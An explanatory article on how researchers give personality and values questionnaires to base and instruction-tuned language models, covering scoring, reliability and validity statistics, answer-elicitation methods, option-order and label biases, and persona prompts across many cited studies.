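# Personality questionnaire responses of base and instruction-tuned language models

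## How do you give a personality test to a language model?

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, such as "is talkative" or "worries a lot", and the person taking it rates how well each one describes them. Psychologists use the ratings to estimate traits. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some want to describe a model's character or compare it with other models, and others hope to predict how it will behave with users. The answers depend a good deal on the model's stage of training, especially on whether its developers have already trained it to be an assistant.

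### Base models and tuned models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Developers create a base model through pretraining, in which they adjust the network on a very large body of text until it predicts the next token well.

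All later training is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies to instructions. Preference training then raises the probability of the kind of reply that human raters, or another model standing in for them, ranked higher. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result. A base model and the tuned model that post-training makes from it form a matched pair. They share their size and pretraining data, so if both take the same test in the same way, post-training accounts for the difference in their answers.

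Given the text "Do you enjoy parties?", a base model continues it with whatever plausibly comes next in a document, such as another quiz question, a reply from a character in a novel or a forum post by a student. "You" refers to whoever is being addressed in that document, and nothing in pretraining makes it refer to the model, so the tester has to specify in the text who is being asked. In post-training, developers train the model on conversations in a fixed format, with marked user and assistant turns, and it learns to write the assistant's turns. "You" in a user's turn then consistently refers to the assistant, and the example replies also contain a lot of information about what this assistant is like.

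### The questionnaires

Most studies start from the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) measures them with 44 items that complete the phrase "I see myself as someone who…", each rated from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The IPIP-NEO has 300 items, 60 for each trait, rated from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave both tests to 18 models, base and tuned. A peer-reviewed version later appeared as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They wanted two tests from different traditions. The BFI was developed from the adjectives people use for one another and the IPIP-NEO from existing theories of personality, so agreement between them is more informative than agreement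 between two versions of one test.

The Short Dark Triad (SD-3) measures Machiavellianism (cynicism and calculated manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and poor self-control). In this test, all three are traits that vary among ordinary people, not diagnoses. Respondents rate 27 items, nine per trait, on a five-point agreement scale. One of the Machiavellianism items is "Most people can be manipulated."

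Values questionnaires ask what a person finds important. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), respondents read short portraits of other people, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", and rate how similar each person is to themselves. This portrait represents conformity, one of ten basic values in the theory behind the test. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares Schwartz's 21-, 40- and 57-item versions. Studies of language models commonly score the responses from 1 to 6. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) changed the pronouns to "they" before giving the 21- and 40-item versions to eight open models.

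Scoring depends on the direction of each item. "Is talkative", item 1 of the BFI, is forward-keyed: agreement counts towards extraversion. "Tends to be quiet", item 21, is reverse-keyed, and agreement counts against it. The scoring rule of IPIP, the public item pool from which the IPIP-NEO comes, gives "very accurate" 5 points on a forward-keyed item and 1 point on a reverse-keyed one, with the steps between in mirror order. On a five-point scale this amounts to subtracting the raw answer from 6. Three invented respondents show the effect:

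| Respondent | "Is talkative" (raw) | "Tends to be quiet" (raw) | "Tends to be quiet" (scored) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Reserved | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |

The reverse-keyed item pulls the third respondent back to the middle of the scale, but how well this works depends on how many such items the scale has. In the BFI key that *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research* reproduces, 4 of the 9 agreeableness items are reverse-keyed, but only 2 of the 10 openness items are. The SD-3's Machiavellianism scale has none. A model that answered 5 to every item would score 3.2 on agreeableness, 4.2 on openness and 5.0 on Machiavellianism, regardless of the items' content. The PVQ has the same weakness, since each portrait describes someone who holds the value. Schwartz usually addresses this by looking at how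 a respondent rates each value relative to the others, but this shows no priorities if the respondent gives every portrait the same number.

### Getting an answer

A language model produces probabilities and text, so a researcher giving it a questionnaire has to decide which output counts as the equivalent of a person ticking a box. *QSTN* (2025), which describes a software framework for questionnaire studies, distinguishes token-probability methods, restricted generation and open generation.

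With token probabilities, the prompt stops just where the answer belongs, and the researcher reads off the probability of each option as the next token. If P(j) is the probability of the digit j, the share of option k among the permitted answers is

$$p_k = \frac{P(k)}{P(1)+P(2)+P(3)+P(4)+P(5)}$$

The researcher can record the most probable option, or keep the whole distribution and compute an average answer, $\sum_k k\,p_k$. Each option needs a token that identifies it uniquely. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out that many commercial services return only the few most probable tokens, so the probabilities of some options are missing. Serapio-García and colleagues had full access to the probabilities of Google's PaLM models and ranked the options directly.

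This always yields an answer, even when the model would have refused. If a tuned model puts 95% of its probability on "I", the beginning of "I don't have a personality", and spreads the other 5% over the digits, the formula scales that 5% up to a complete set of answers. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable option at the first token with the model's written reply, using opinion-survey questions and six tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters and in 13.3% for the version with 70 billion. Refusals explained much of this, as the small model refused up to 51.4% of the time, but a considerable part of the mismatch had other causes. These models are old, and the fall with size suggests that the problem shrinks as models get better at following instructions.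 It is still a reason to check some written replies before trusting the probabilities. *Survey Response Generation* mentions another precaution, which is to start the model's reply with "My answer is" and read the probabilities after those words.

Restricted generation lets the model write but limits what it can write. In the strict form, software blocks every token except the permitted options, so the model cannot refuse. Serapio-García and colleagues used this for the models whose probabilities they could not reliably obtain, and had the software return the most likely option from a list such as "1" to "5". In the looser form, the prompt demands a format, and a model can still refuse, though it tends to do so less often. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports this for a different task, judging whether texts are offensive while answering as some persona. When the prompt did not insist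 on an answer, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model refused 74.29% of the time.

In open generation, the model replies freely and the researcher classifies the reply afterwards. The pipeline in *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) first strips noise such as line breaks, then flags apologies and refusals, and finally maps each remaining reply to the answer option it most resembles. For that last step, counting the words a reply shared with each option worked better than a classifier trained for the purpose. With a plain prompt, the simple rules flagged 0.07% of the tuned models' replies as refusals or apologies and rejected 1.99% because they matched no option. When the prompt specified a structured format, no model refused and the rejected share fell to 1.17%. Open generation is the only one of these methods that shows when a model has refused. The researcher must still decide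 how to handle refusals, and dropping them leaves a profile that describes only the items the model answered.

These methods are all hard to apply to base models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that researchers began ranking option probabilities because early base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that nobody could interpret their free completions. Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) still used free text in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*. They gave the items of a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to mostly base models, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and LLaMA, and had a second model classify the output. Such scores reflect the classifier's mistakes as well as the text, and a model may continue an item without answering it.

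The more common solution is a completion-style prompt, a text whose natural next token is a rating. The tester might write a line with the statement "I am the life of the party", then a line reading "Rating from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate):", and stop after the colon. Serapio-García and colleagues built all their prompts this way. Each begins by asking for a response that matches a short biography ("I like to garden", "I live on a farm"), then introduces the item, and ends with the scale and a colon. The biography is a persona prompt, and it gives the word "you" someone to refer to.

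A worked example can show a base model the answer format, but it also influences the answers. When Wang and colleagues included a sample question with the answer "C", the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under a strict instruction without the sample. That was a tuned model, but a base model relies on the pattern of the preceding text at least as much. Comparing a base model with its tuned version is also difficult because a completion-style prompt lacks the chat format the tuned model was trained on, while using separate prompts means that the two models differ in wording as well as training.

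### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a test measures. Its usual summary is Cronbach's alpha, which needs many respondents who differ from each other. A single model is one respondent, so Serapio-García and colleagues created variation through the prompt: 50 biographies, 5 ways of introducing the item and 5 wordings of the scale give 1,250 combinations, and each combination counts as a simulated respondent. For a scale with k items,

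$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item i across respondents and $\sigma_X^2$ the variance of their total scores. The variance of a total equals the sum of the item variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between items. If respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others, the covariances are positive, the total varies much more than the items do separately, and alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, the covariances vanish and alpha is 0.

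Alpha is negative when item scores tend to move in opposite directions after reverse-scoring. For example, if two items each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.5, their total has a variance of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/1) = −2. A language model can produce this pattern if its answers depend on the prompt but not on the statement being rated, so that some prompts lead to high numbers and others to low ones. "Is talkative" and "tends to be quiet" then get the same raw answer as each other under each prompt, and after the second item is reverse-scored, one score rises whenever the other falls. PaLM 62B, a base model, had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67 on the scales of the IPIP-NEO. On a scale without reverse-keyed items, the same behaviour would push alpha up towards 1.

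Alpha also rises with the number of items. If items have equal variance and an average correlation of only 0.1, alpha is 0.47 for an 8-item scale and 0.87 for a 60-item scale, the length of those in the IPIP-NEO. For this reason, Serapio-García and colleagues also computed two other indices, Guttman's lambda-6 and McDonald's omega, and accepted a scale only if all three were at least 0.70. They graded anything below 0.50 as unacceptable and 0.90 or more as excellent. In people, the BFI has an average alpha of about 0.83. The short value scales have lower alphas even in people. Schwartz reports an average of 0.64 for the 40-item PVQ and 0.57 for the 21-item version.

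Validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and a reliable test can lack it. Convergent validity means that two tests of the same trait agree. Here, scores for the same trait on the IPIP-NEO and the BFI, such as extraversion, had to correlate at 0.60 or higher. Discriminant validity means that a scale correlates less with tests of other traits than with tests of the same trait. The correlations between matching traits had to exceed those between non-matching traits by at least 0.40 on average. Criterion validity means that scores relate to outside facts in the way theory predicts. Agreeable people are less aggressive, so agreeableness scores should fall as aggression scores rise.

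In that last test, the measures of aggression, mood, values and creativity were also questionnaires, and the same model filled them in under the same 1,250 prompts. Good results therefore show that a model can answer coherently as many different people, but they provide little evidence about how it behaves outside questionnaires. They also do not establish a default profile, meaning the scores the model gets with no persona. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) examines a more basic question, whether inventories developed and validated for humans appropriately describe language models in the first place.

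### Consistent in what respect?

When a study calls a model's answers consistent, it can mean that the model gives the same answers when the same prompt runs again. If the software always picks the most probable token, or if the researcher reads probabilities directly, this repetition is practically guaranteed and carries no information about the model. It is informative only when the software samples tokens at random according to their probabilities, as Schelb and colleagues did, and even then it shows only how concentrated the probabilities are for that one prompt.

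Consistency is harder when the instruction, the option labels or the option order changes but the content stays the same. Wang and colleagues asked each question ten times with the options shuffled and computed the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if the same answer comes back every time. For the small Llama 2 chat model under the loosest instruction, the entropy was 1.19 for first-token answers and 0.41 for written ones. The lower figure may partly reflect repeated refusals, which were counted as answers. A model that always picked the option labelled "A" would answer identically on every run with a fixed order, but its answers would change when shuffling put a different option under that label. Song and colleagues present the scale once from low to high and once from high to low, then average the two results. This cancels a simple preference for one end of the list, but the average alone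 doesn't show whether the model had that preference.

Alpha measures consistency across the items of one trait. Researchers take this kind of consistency, more readily than other kinds, as a sign of a stable disposition, which is fair for people. But a language model can also give matching answers because it recognises the theme that the items share. Questionnaire items are fairly transparent. For example, "is talkative" and "is outgoing, sociable" are plainly about the same trait. When Song and colleagues rewrote questionnaire items so that the trait or value behind them was less obvious, the models' answers to items of the same scale agreed less.

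## Do base models answer consistently enough to be given a score?

A questionnaire score is an average over items, so a researcher can compute one even from random answers. The score describes the respondent only if the answers are consistent with each other. The first studies to give questionnaires to language models focused more on the scores than on whether the answers were consistent.

### Early studies of GPT-3

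In *Who is GPT-3?*, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) tested OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the HEXACO and a 21-item values scale made of short portraits. The HEXACO has 60 items and measures honesty-humility along with five traits that broadly resemble the Big Five. The researchers prompted the model with each item separately and sampled 100 answers per item at each of ten temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. They also took one answer per item at temperature 0, where the output never changes. The paper names the model only as "DaVinci", so it is unclear whether it was a base model or an early tuned version.

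GPT-3's average scores on the six HEXACO traits ranged from 3.05 to 3.75 on a five-point scale, and those of the human comparison groups from 2.87 to 3.98. The similarity is weak evidence of a human-like personality, because a respondent who picked numbers at random would average about 3 on every trait. GPT-3's scores also varied much less than people's, which Miotto and colleagues took as possible evidence of a consistent personality at a given temperature. But the human scores varied between different people, while GPT-3's varied between repeated draws from the same prompts. When the researchers asked GPT-3 for its age and gender, the ages ranged from 13 to 75 and about two thirds of the gender answers were "female", so the draws did not describe any one person.

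GPT-3 endorsed all ten values on the values scale, with averages between 4.5 and 6 out of 6. Tradition and stimulation, which people seldom value equally, both averaged about 5.1. The researchers then repeated the test with all earlier items and answers included in the prompt. The averages for conformity, tradition, security and power fell below 3, while those for universalism, benevolence, self-direction and stimulation stayed above 5. This was a recognisable set of priorities, but the relations between the values were still unlike those in people. Universalism and stimulation correlated at −0.94 across runs, compared with 0.28 in the human data.

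Another early study, summarised in *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024), had more positive results. It gave a Big Five inventory to five models, including GPT-3 and the open base models GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX, and found human-like scores and internal consistency, especially in the GPT family. Serapio-García and colleagues objected to this literature in general, arguing that descriptive accounts of consistency don't establish reliability, and that random sampling adds a different amount of noise to each item, which makes reliability statistics hard to interpret.

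### Six base models and their tuned versions

The researchers' own design used the same 1,250 combinations of biography, instruction and answer scale for every item, so they could check whether a profile that scored high on one extraversion item also scored high on the next. Each model answered 419 items under every combination, for a total of 523,750 answers per model. Of the 419 items, 75 came from the tests of mood, aggression, values and creativity. Each prompt contained only one item, so no answer could influence a later one.

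Twelve of the 18 models form six matched pairs. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The preprint reports the following results, with the base model's figure first in each cell:

| Base model / tuned model | Alpha of the IPIP-NEO neuroticism scale | Average correlation between the two tests' scores for the same trait | Same-trait correlation minus other-trait correlation |
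|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B / Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.10 / 0.96 | 0.05 / 0.87 | −0.24 / 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B / Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.03 / 0.80 | −0.01 / 0.59 | −0.03 / 0.15 |
| Llama 2 13B / Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.02 / 0.93 | −0.01 / 0.82 | −0.05 / 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B / Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.00 / 0.92 | 0.00 / 0.80 | −0.02 / 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B / Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.04 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.28 | −0.01 / 0.09 |
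| Mixtral 8x7B / Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.12 / 0.93 | 0.04 / 0.80 | 0.01 / 0.40 |
| *Required to pass* | *0.70* | *0.60* | *0.40* |

The preprint's figures for Llama 2-Chat are slightly inconsistent. Its summary table lists 0.82 and 0.39 for the 70B model in the last two columns, which would put the model just below the threshold for discriminant validity, and its text lists a same-trait correlation of 0.83 for the 13B model. These differences are much smaller than the gap between base and tuned models. The tuned model had better convergent validity in all 30 comparisons, which covered six pairs of models on five traits.

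Alpha is roughly the share of the variation in total scores that the items have in common. Across all five traits, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.05 for Llama 2 7B, so about 95% of the differences between that model's simulated respondents were noise. The base Mixtral model's alphas ranged from 0.08 to 0.16. PaLM 62B had the widest range, from −0.55 for conscientiousness to 0.67 for agreeableness. Its tuned version, Flan-PaLM 62B, averaged in the mid to high 0.90s over all the reliability indices, although its alpha for openness was only 0.84.

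Larger models were more reliable only if they were tuned. Llama 2 70B was no more reliable than Llama 2 7B, both base models. Among tuned models, alphas ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 for Flan-PaLM 8B and from 0.95 to 0.98 for Flan-PaLM 540B, and the correlation between the two tests rose from 0.69 to 0.90. Even Flan-PaLM 8B was far more consistent than any of the base models, including much larger ones. Mistral 7B Instruct, though also tuned, had alphas between 0.29 and 0.53, well above those of its base model but too low for its scores to mean much.

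This evidence does not support reporting a Big Five profile for these six base models under these prompts. The software will still calculate an average for each trait, but these averages are unrelated to the scores from a second test of the same traits.

### Two kinds of inconsistency

The other two reliability indices show that the base models failed in different ways. Guttman's lambda-6 measures how well a regression predicts each item from all the others, and McDonald's omega measures how far a single common factor accounts for the answers. PaLM 62B had a lambda-6 between 0.92 and 0.99 and an omega of 1.00 on every IPIP-NEO scale, values that would normally count as excellent.

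These two measures can be high while alpha is low because a regression or a factor can use negative relations between items as easily as positive ones. PaLM's answers to different items predicted one another almost perfectly, but after reverse-scoring, many of them moved in opposite directions, as happens when answers depend on the prompt rather than the statement. Two other results fit this reading. PaLM's score for a trait on one test correlated more strongly with *other* traits on the second test (0.29 on average, ignoring the sign) than with the same trait (0.05). On each BFI scale, the 25th and 75th percentiles of its scores were identical, so at least half of the 1,250 profiles received the same score.

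The open base models' answers look closer to random. For Llama 2 13B, for example, lambda-6 was between 0.05 and 0.11 on all scales. Random answers would give about 0.05, because a regression on 59 items with only 1,250 profiles fits some noise by chance. These models' answers to one item had almost no correlation, positive or negative, with their answers to another.

Part of the contrast may come from the method, since the researchers read probabilities directly only for the PaLM models. They used the same method for the base and tuned models in each pair, so this difference does not affect the comparison between them.

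Base models had one apparent success when their scores were correlated with other questionnaires. PaLM 62B's agreeableness scores fell as its aggression scores rose, as they do in people, and strongly enough to count as good criterion validity. But its openness scores correlated negatively with creativity, when the correlation should be positive. A model whose answers depend mostly on the prompt could produce both results by chance. If some prompts raise all its answers, the sign of the correlation between two scales depends on how many of their items are reverse-keyed. The base Llama 2 and Mixtral models showed no adequate relation between agreeableness and aggression.

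### What the biographies test

The 50 biographies, which are supposed to produce most of the differences between profiles, come from a dataset of short self-descriptions written for chatbot research. Some include statements about personality, such as "I'm usually very shy" or "People notice how organized I am". Many contain only facts and tastes, such as owning an iPhone 7, liking boots or having a father who was a truck driver. To get a high alpha, a model has to infer what the person is like from these few sentences and apply that to 60 statements presented one at a time.

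A base model's failure therefore means that it did not answer as the same described person across all the items. A model with a fixed character of its own would also fail, because if it ignored the biographies and gave each item the same answer every time, there would be no variance from which to calculate alpha. Something similar happened with Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, another tuned version of PaLM, which gave two of the items an identical answer under all 1,250 prompts. The researchers had to drop those items to compute its reliability.

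Base models may still have a default profile despite their low alphas. Studies that repeat a questionnaire without assigning the model a persona come closer to measuring it. One of them, *The Personality Illusion* (2025), reports that instruction-tuned models also varied less than base models on five of six traits.

It's less clear what a default profile would be in a base model. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats such a model as a mixture of the many people who wrote its training text. If the prompt doesn't describe the respondent, any of them could be answering, and their average need not resemble any one person. Inconsistent answers would then be the correct prediction for a text whose author is unknown. That argument doesn't apply to the failures above, though, because every prompt contained a description, however thin.

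### Could the answer format be the problem?

Base models may be able to represent a described person but still fail to express that representation in the questionnaire's format. The prompts used by Serapio-García and colleagues end so that a digit is the natural next token, but they open with the instruction "For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description". Only post-training teaches a model to follow instructions. A base model may predict that a number comes next without basing that number on the biography several lines earlier.

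Restricting the output to the digits 1 to 5 can't make their relative probabilities depend on the right part of the text.

There are two reasons to take this explanation seriously. First, Serapio-García and colleagues suggest something similar. They note that reliability and validity improved along the same lines as reading comprehension, question answering and reasoning, and hypothesise that the same mechanisms are at work. Second, the tuning that made the difference for PaLM used FLAN, a collection of mostly ordinary language tasks rewritten as instructions, many with a list of permitted answers. These tasks are good practice at choosing an option in response to a text, but they contain little about the character of an assistant. Even so, alpha on the conscientiousness scale rose from −0.55 to 0.96 after this tuning.

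The lack of any improvement with size is some evidence that format was not the only obstacle. Larger base models are generally better at working out a task from its context, so if format were the only obstacle, Llama 2 70B would probably have done at least a little better than the 7B model. This is not decisive, because all three models may have been too weak for such a prompt to work.

Researchers can help a base model with the format by showing it worked examples or by writing the questionnaire as an interview transcript. Serapio-García and colleagues avoided both. Examples would bias the tendencies they wanted to measure. In an interview transcript, each answer depends on the earlier ones and their order, and a respondent may answer an interviewer differently from a form. They also cite evidence that base models give too much weight to recent text, which makes long prompts risky. These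 are sound reasons for a standardised test, but avoiding both methods meant that the test conditions suited the tuned models better than the base models.

GPT-3 showed clearer priorities in the second experiment on values, an early hint that more context can help. The earlier answers in the prompt showed the model the format and gave it a respondent whose answers it could continue. But they also gave it numbers to copy or vary, so the clearer priorities may have come from the transcript.

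Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, built prompts that suit base models better. They had base models complete the text "Question: Tell me about yourself", which produced about 10,000 first-person life stories. To estimate each narrator's demographics, they added demographic questions after the story and sampled several answers. They then matched the stories to participants in three American opinion surveys and asked each simulated person the survey questions one after another.

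Compared with other ways of describing a person to a model, the stories brought the distribution of answers up to 18% closer to the human one and improved measures of consistency by up to 27%. A long first-person story resembles the text that base models learned from, and it narrows down who the narrator could be much more than "I like to garden" does. In the researchers' experience, tuned models were unsuitable for this work because they wrote short, evasive life stories and then answered in an unrealistically positive way. A follow-up, *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), extends the stories into multi-turn interviews and has another model check them for consistency. These gains come from comparing prompts, so we can't use them to judge whether a base model with a good prompt matches a tuned one.

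*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three much newer models, Qwen3 14B and Olmo 3 7B and 32B, on 59 questions about economic opinions. The base models received a dialogue between an interviewer and a participant, in which an earlier turn revealed, for example, that the participant was a Democrat or had a high income. The tuned models were told to simulate such a participant. All the models answered in free text rather than digits, without seeing any options, and another language model assigned each reply to one of four answer categories.

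The base models came closer to the human answers in all three pairs. The researchers measured the error as the distance that probability has to travel along the ordered answer categories to turn the model's distribution into the human one, averaged over seven conditions:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 |

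Spreading the answers evenly over the four categories would give an error of 0.582, and two of the three tuned models did worse. Grief-Albert and colleagues also checked whether the groups that differ most among real people differ most in the simulations. The rank correlation between the real and simulated differences was 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for the tuned models. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the tuned models about doubled them.

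This makes it hard to claim that base models generally cannot adjust their answers to a described respondent. The main findings also held when the researchers read the probabilities of the options at the first token, so the findings did not depend on free-text answers. The newer models may have an advantage over the 2023 ones because developers now often include instruction-like text in the later stages of pretraining.

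But the result concerns groups, while alpha depends on whether each individual's answers go together. Suppose 60% of Democrats agree with one statement and 60% with another. A model that draws every answer independently can reproduce both figures and still have an alpha of zero, even if nearly all the real people who agree with the first statement also agree with the second. Economic opinions are also easier to infer from a party label than answers to 60 neuroticism items are from a few lines about someone's hobbies. To settle whether format explains the failures on personality tests, researchers would have to give the IPIP-NEO to the same base models twice, once with the original prompts and once with long life stories in an interview format, both times without showing the model its answers to other items. If alpha rose to the level of the tuned models with the new prompts, the prompt would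 explain most of the original result.

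## How far do the order and labels of the options decide the answer?

If a base model's ratings depend more on the prompt than on the statement, the list of answer options is an obvious part of the prompt to check. A researcher can change the order of the options, and the letter or digit that usually precedes each one, without changing the question or the answers themselves.

### The census experiment

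*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) showed early on how much the order and labels of the options matter. The researchers took 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, schooling, health insurance and income. They put the questions to 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, including base models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3 and tuned models such as Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4. Each prompt contained one question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:", and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter.

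With the options in the Census Bureau's order, the base models' answers depended little on the questions. Americans split almost evenly on the question about sex, while most answer "No" to the one about giving birth in the past 12 months. But each model spread its probability across the options to about the same degree on both questions. Larger models spread it more widely than smaller ones, whatever the question.

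The researchers then ran through every possible order of the options, or a sample of orders for the longest lists and for OpenAI's models. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so each answer had its turn as option A. Averaging over the orders gives the adjusted response, which is the average probability of each answer whatever its letter. It also gives the average probability of each letter whatever its answer, and from this they computed the A-bias:

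$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

If the order of the k options makes no difference to a model, the model puts exactly 1/k of its probability on the letter A, because each answer appears under A equally often. Its A-bias is then 0. With two options, the A-bias ranges from −0.5 for a model that never picks A to 0.5 for one that always does.

Suppose an item has the options "agree" and "disagree", and two invented models answer it in both orders:

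| | P("agree") when it is A | P("agree") when it is B | Adjusted agreement | A-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second model | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The first model picks A with probability 0.8 in one order and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 in the other. The average is 0.7, which is 0.2 above chance, so its A-bias is 0.2. The second model picks A with probability 0.7 in both orders, so it has the same A-bias but no preference left after adjustment. A researcher who used only the first order would have reported clear agreement with the item from both models.

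With two options, the adjusted agreement is half the sum of the two probabilities and the A-bias is half their difference. The two measures can therefore vary separately, as long as both probabilities stay between 0 and 1. For example, a model with an adjusted agreement of 0.95 can't have an A-bias above 0.05.

All 43 models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with up to a few billion parameters, some of which chose A almost regardless of the question. After adjustment, the base models' answers to every question were close to uniform at every model size, like those of the second model in the table. The earlier differences between small and large base models had therefore come mostly from the strength of the bias.

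Tuned models had an A-bias of about the same strength, but their adjusted answers varied more from question to question, so the content of the options had some effect. Tuning clearly brought the answers closer to the US census only among the largest models. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

These results held for the open models under eight other prompts, including one that asked the questions in the second person and one written as an interview. Opinion surveys gave similar results.

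### Why the letter A?

In the main experiment, A always labelled the first option, so the preference could have been for the letter or for the first position. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the two in five families of base models by also shuffling the letters, so that a list might begin with "B. Male" followed by "A. Female". Both effects appeared on most questions, but the letter usually mattered more, especially in small models.

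The researchers suspected that models choose "A" more often because it is a common first word in English sentences. If so, they should choose "I" even more often, and the small models did switch to favouring "I" when it replaced "B" as a label. With labels such as R, S and N, which are closer in frequency, the preference for particular letters weakened somewhat, but an option's position in the list mattered more.

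This is to be expected from a model that has learned which tokens tend to follow which. When the question gives it little information, the general frequency of a token determines the answer. Changing the labels does not solve the problem, because another irrelevant feature of the list then determines the answer.

### Rewording the question

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers also shift with the form of a question. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, tested whether language models' answers shift in the same way. They rewrote opinion questions, for example by reversing the options or turning a neutral choice into "Wouldn't you agree that…?" As a control, they added typing errors and scrambled letters, which barely affect people's answers. Of the resulting 2,578 pairs of questions, 271 tested the effect of reversed order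 and 176 tested the tendency to agree. Nine models answered each version 50 times.

The nine models included Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. The base models were more likely than the chat models to change their answers when questions were reworded in ways that sway people, particularly when the new wording invited agreement or replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden". The chat models reacted more to the typing errors. They also mostly reacted more strongly when the researchers switched between an even and an odd number of options. Model size made no consistent difference.

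The chat models changed their answers less than their base versions did when a question was leading, but not when it contained misspellings. A respondent with a settled opinion would give the same answer in both cases.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested agreement wording in English, German and Polish, and found that rephrasing questions as yes/no questions significantly changed the answers across models and tasks. In English the models leaned towards "No", the opposite of the human tendency to agree, according to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). That paper's own tests show that tuned models, including recent reasoning models, can still lean heavily towards either "Yes" or "No".

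### Newer matched pairs

The census experiment and the Llama 2 comparison mostly used models that are now several generations old. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested six newer matched pairs from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Falcon 3 families on questions with right answers. Each label was correct equally often, so an unbiased model should use each one about equally often. They measured bias as the share of answers that would have to move to another label to make all labels equally common.

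Tuned models usually had less of this bias. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was less biased than its base model on all ten datasets. On average, its bias was 0.11 rather than 0.28 on yes/no questions, 0.26 rather than 0.33 on questions with the labels 0, 1 and 2, and 0.05 rather than 0.10 on questions with the letters A to D. The result for digits is the most relevant to personality scales, but it is hard to interpret because each digit always stood for the same answer. A preference for "1" may therefore have been a preference for the answer it stood for.

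On one dataset of simple yes/no reading questions, the base Llama model was right 59.0% of the time and the tuned one 86.6%. Bhatt and Ivanova then corrected for label bias by subtracting from each label's log-probability its average over a set of sample questions. This raised the base model to about 88% and the tuned model to about 89%. The base model had processed the texts nearly as well as the tuned one, but its preference for one answer word had lowered its score. Answer format may also explain the failures on the IPIP-NEO.

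The correction requires questions whose right answers are known and evenly balanced, and a personality test has no right answers. Researchers also can't reliably reuse a correction calculated on other material. A correction taken from another model or prompt kept most of its benefit in only about 10% of cases, and one taken from another dataset did so in 22%.

Political questionnaires are closer to personality tests, since they have no right answers either. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, gave models 60 questions as answered by a Swiss member of parliament and had them predict the same person's answer to another question. They repeated this for 192 members and seven such questions. The table shows the average probability of "yes", its standard deviation over all questions and members, and how often the more probable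 answer was the member's own:

| Model | "Yes", base | "Yes", tuned | Correct, base | Correct, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.8% (±23.3) | 44.4% (±38.0) | 48.8% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.2% (±9.0) | 50.4% (±41.0) | 54.5% | 83.9% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.0% (±0.0) | 9.9% (±24.8) | 35.1% | 37.1% |

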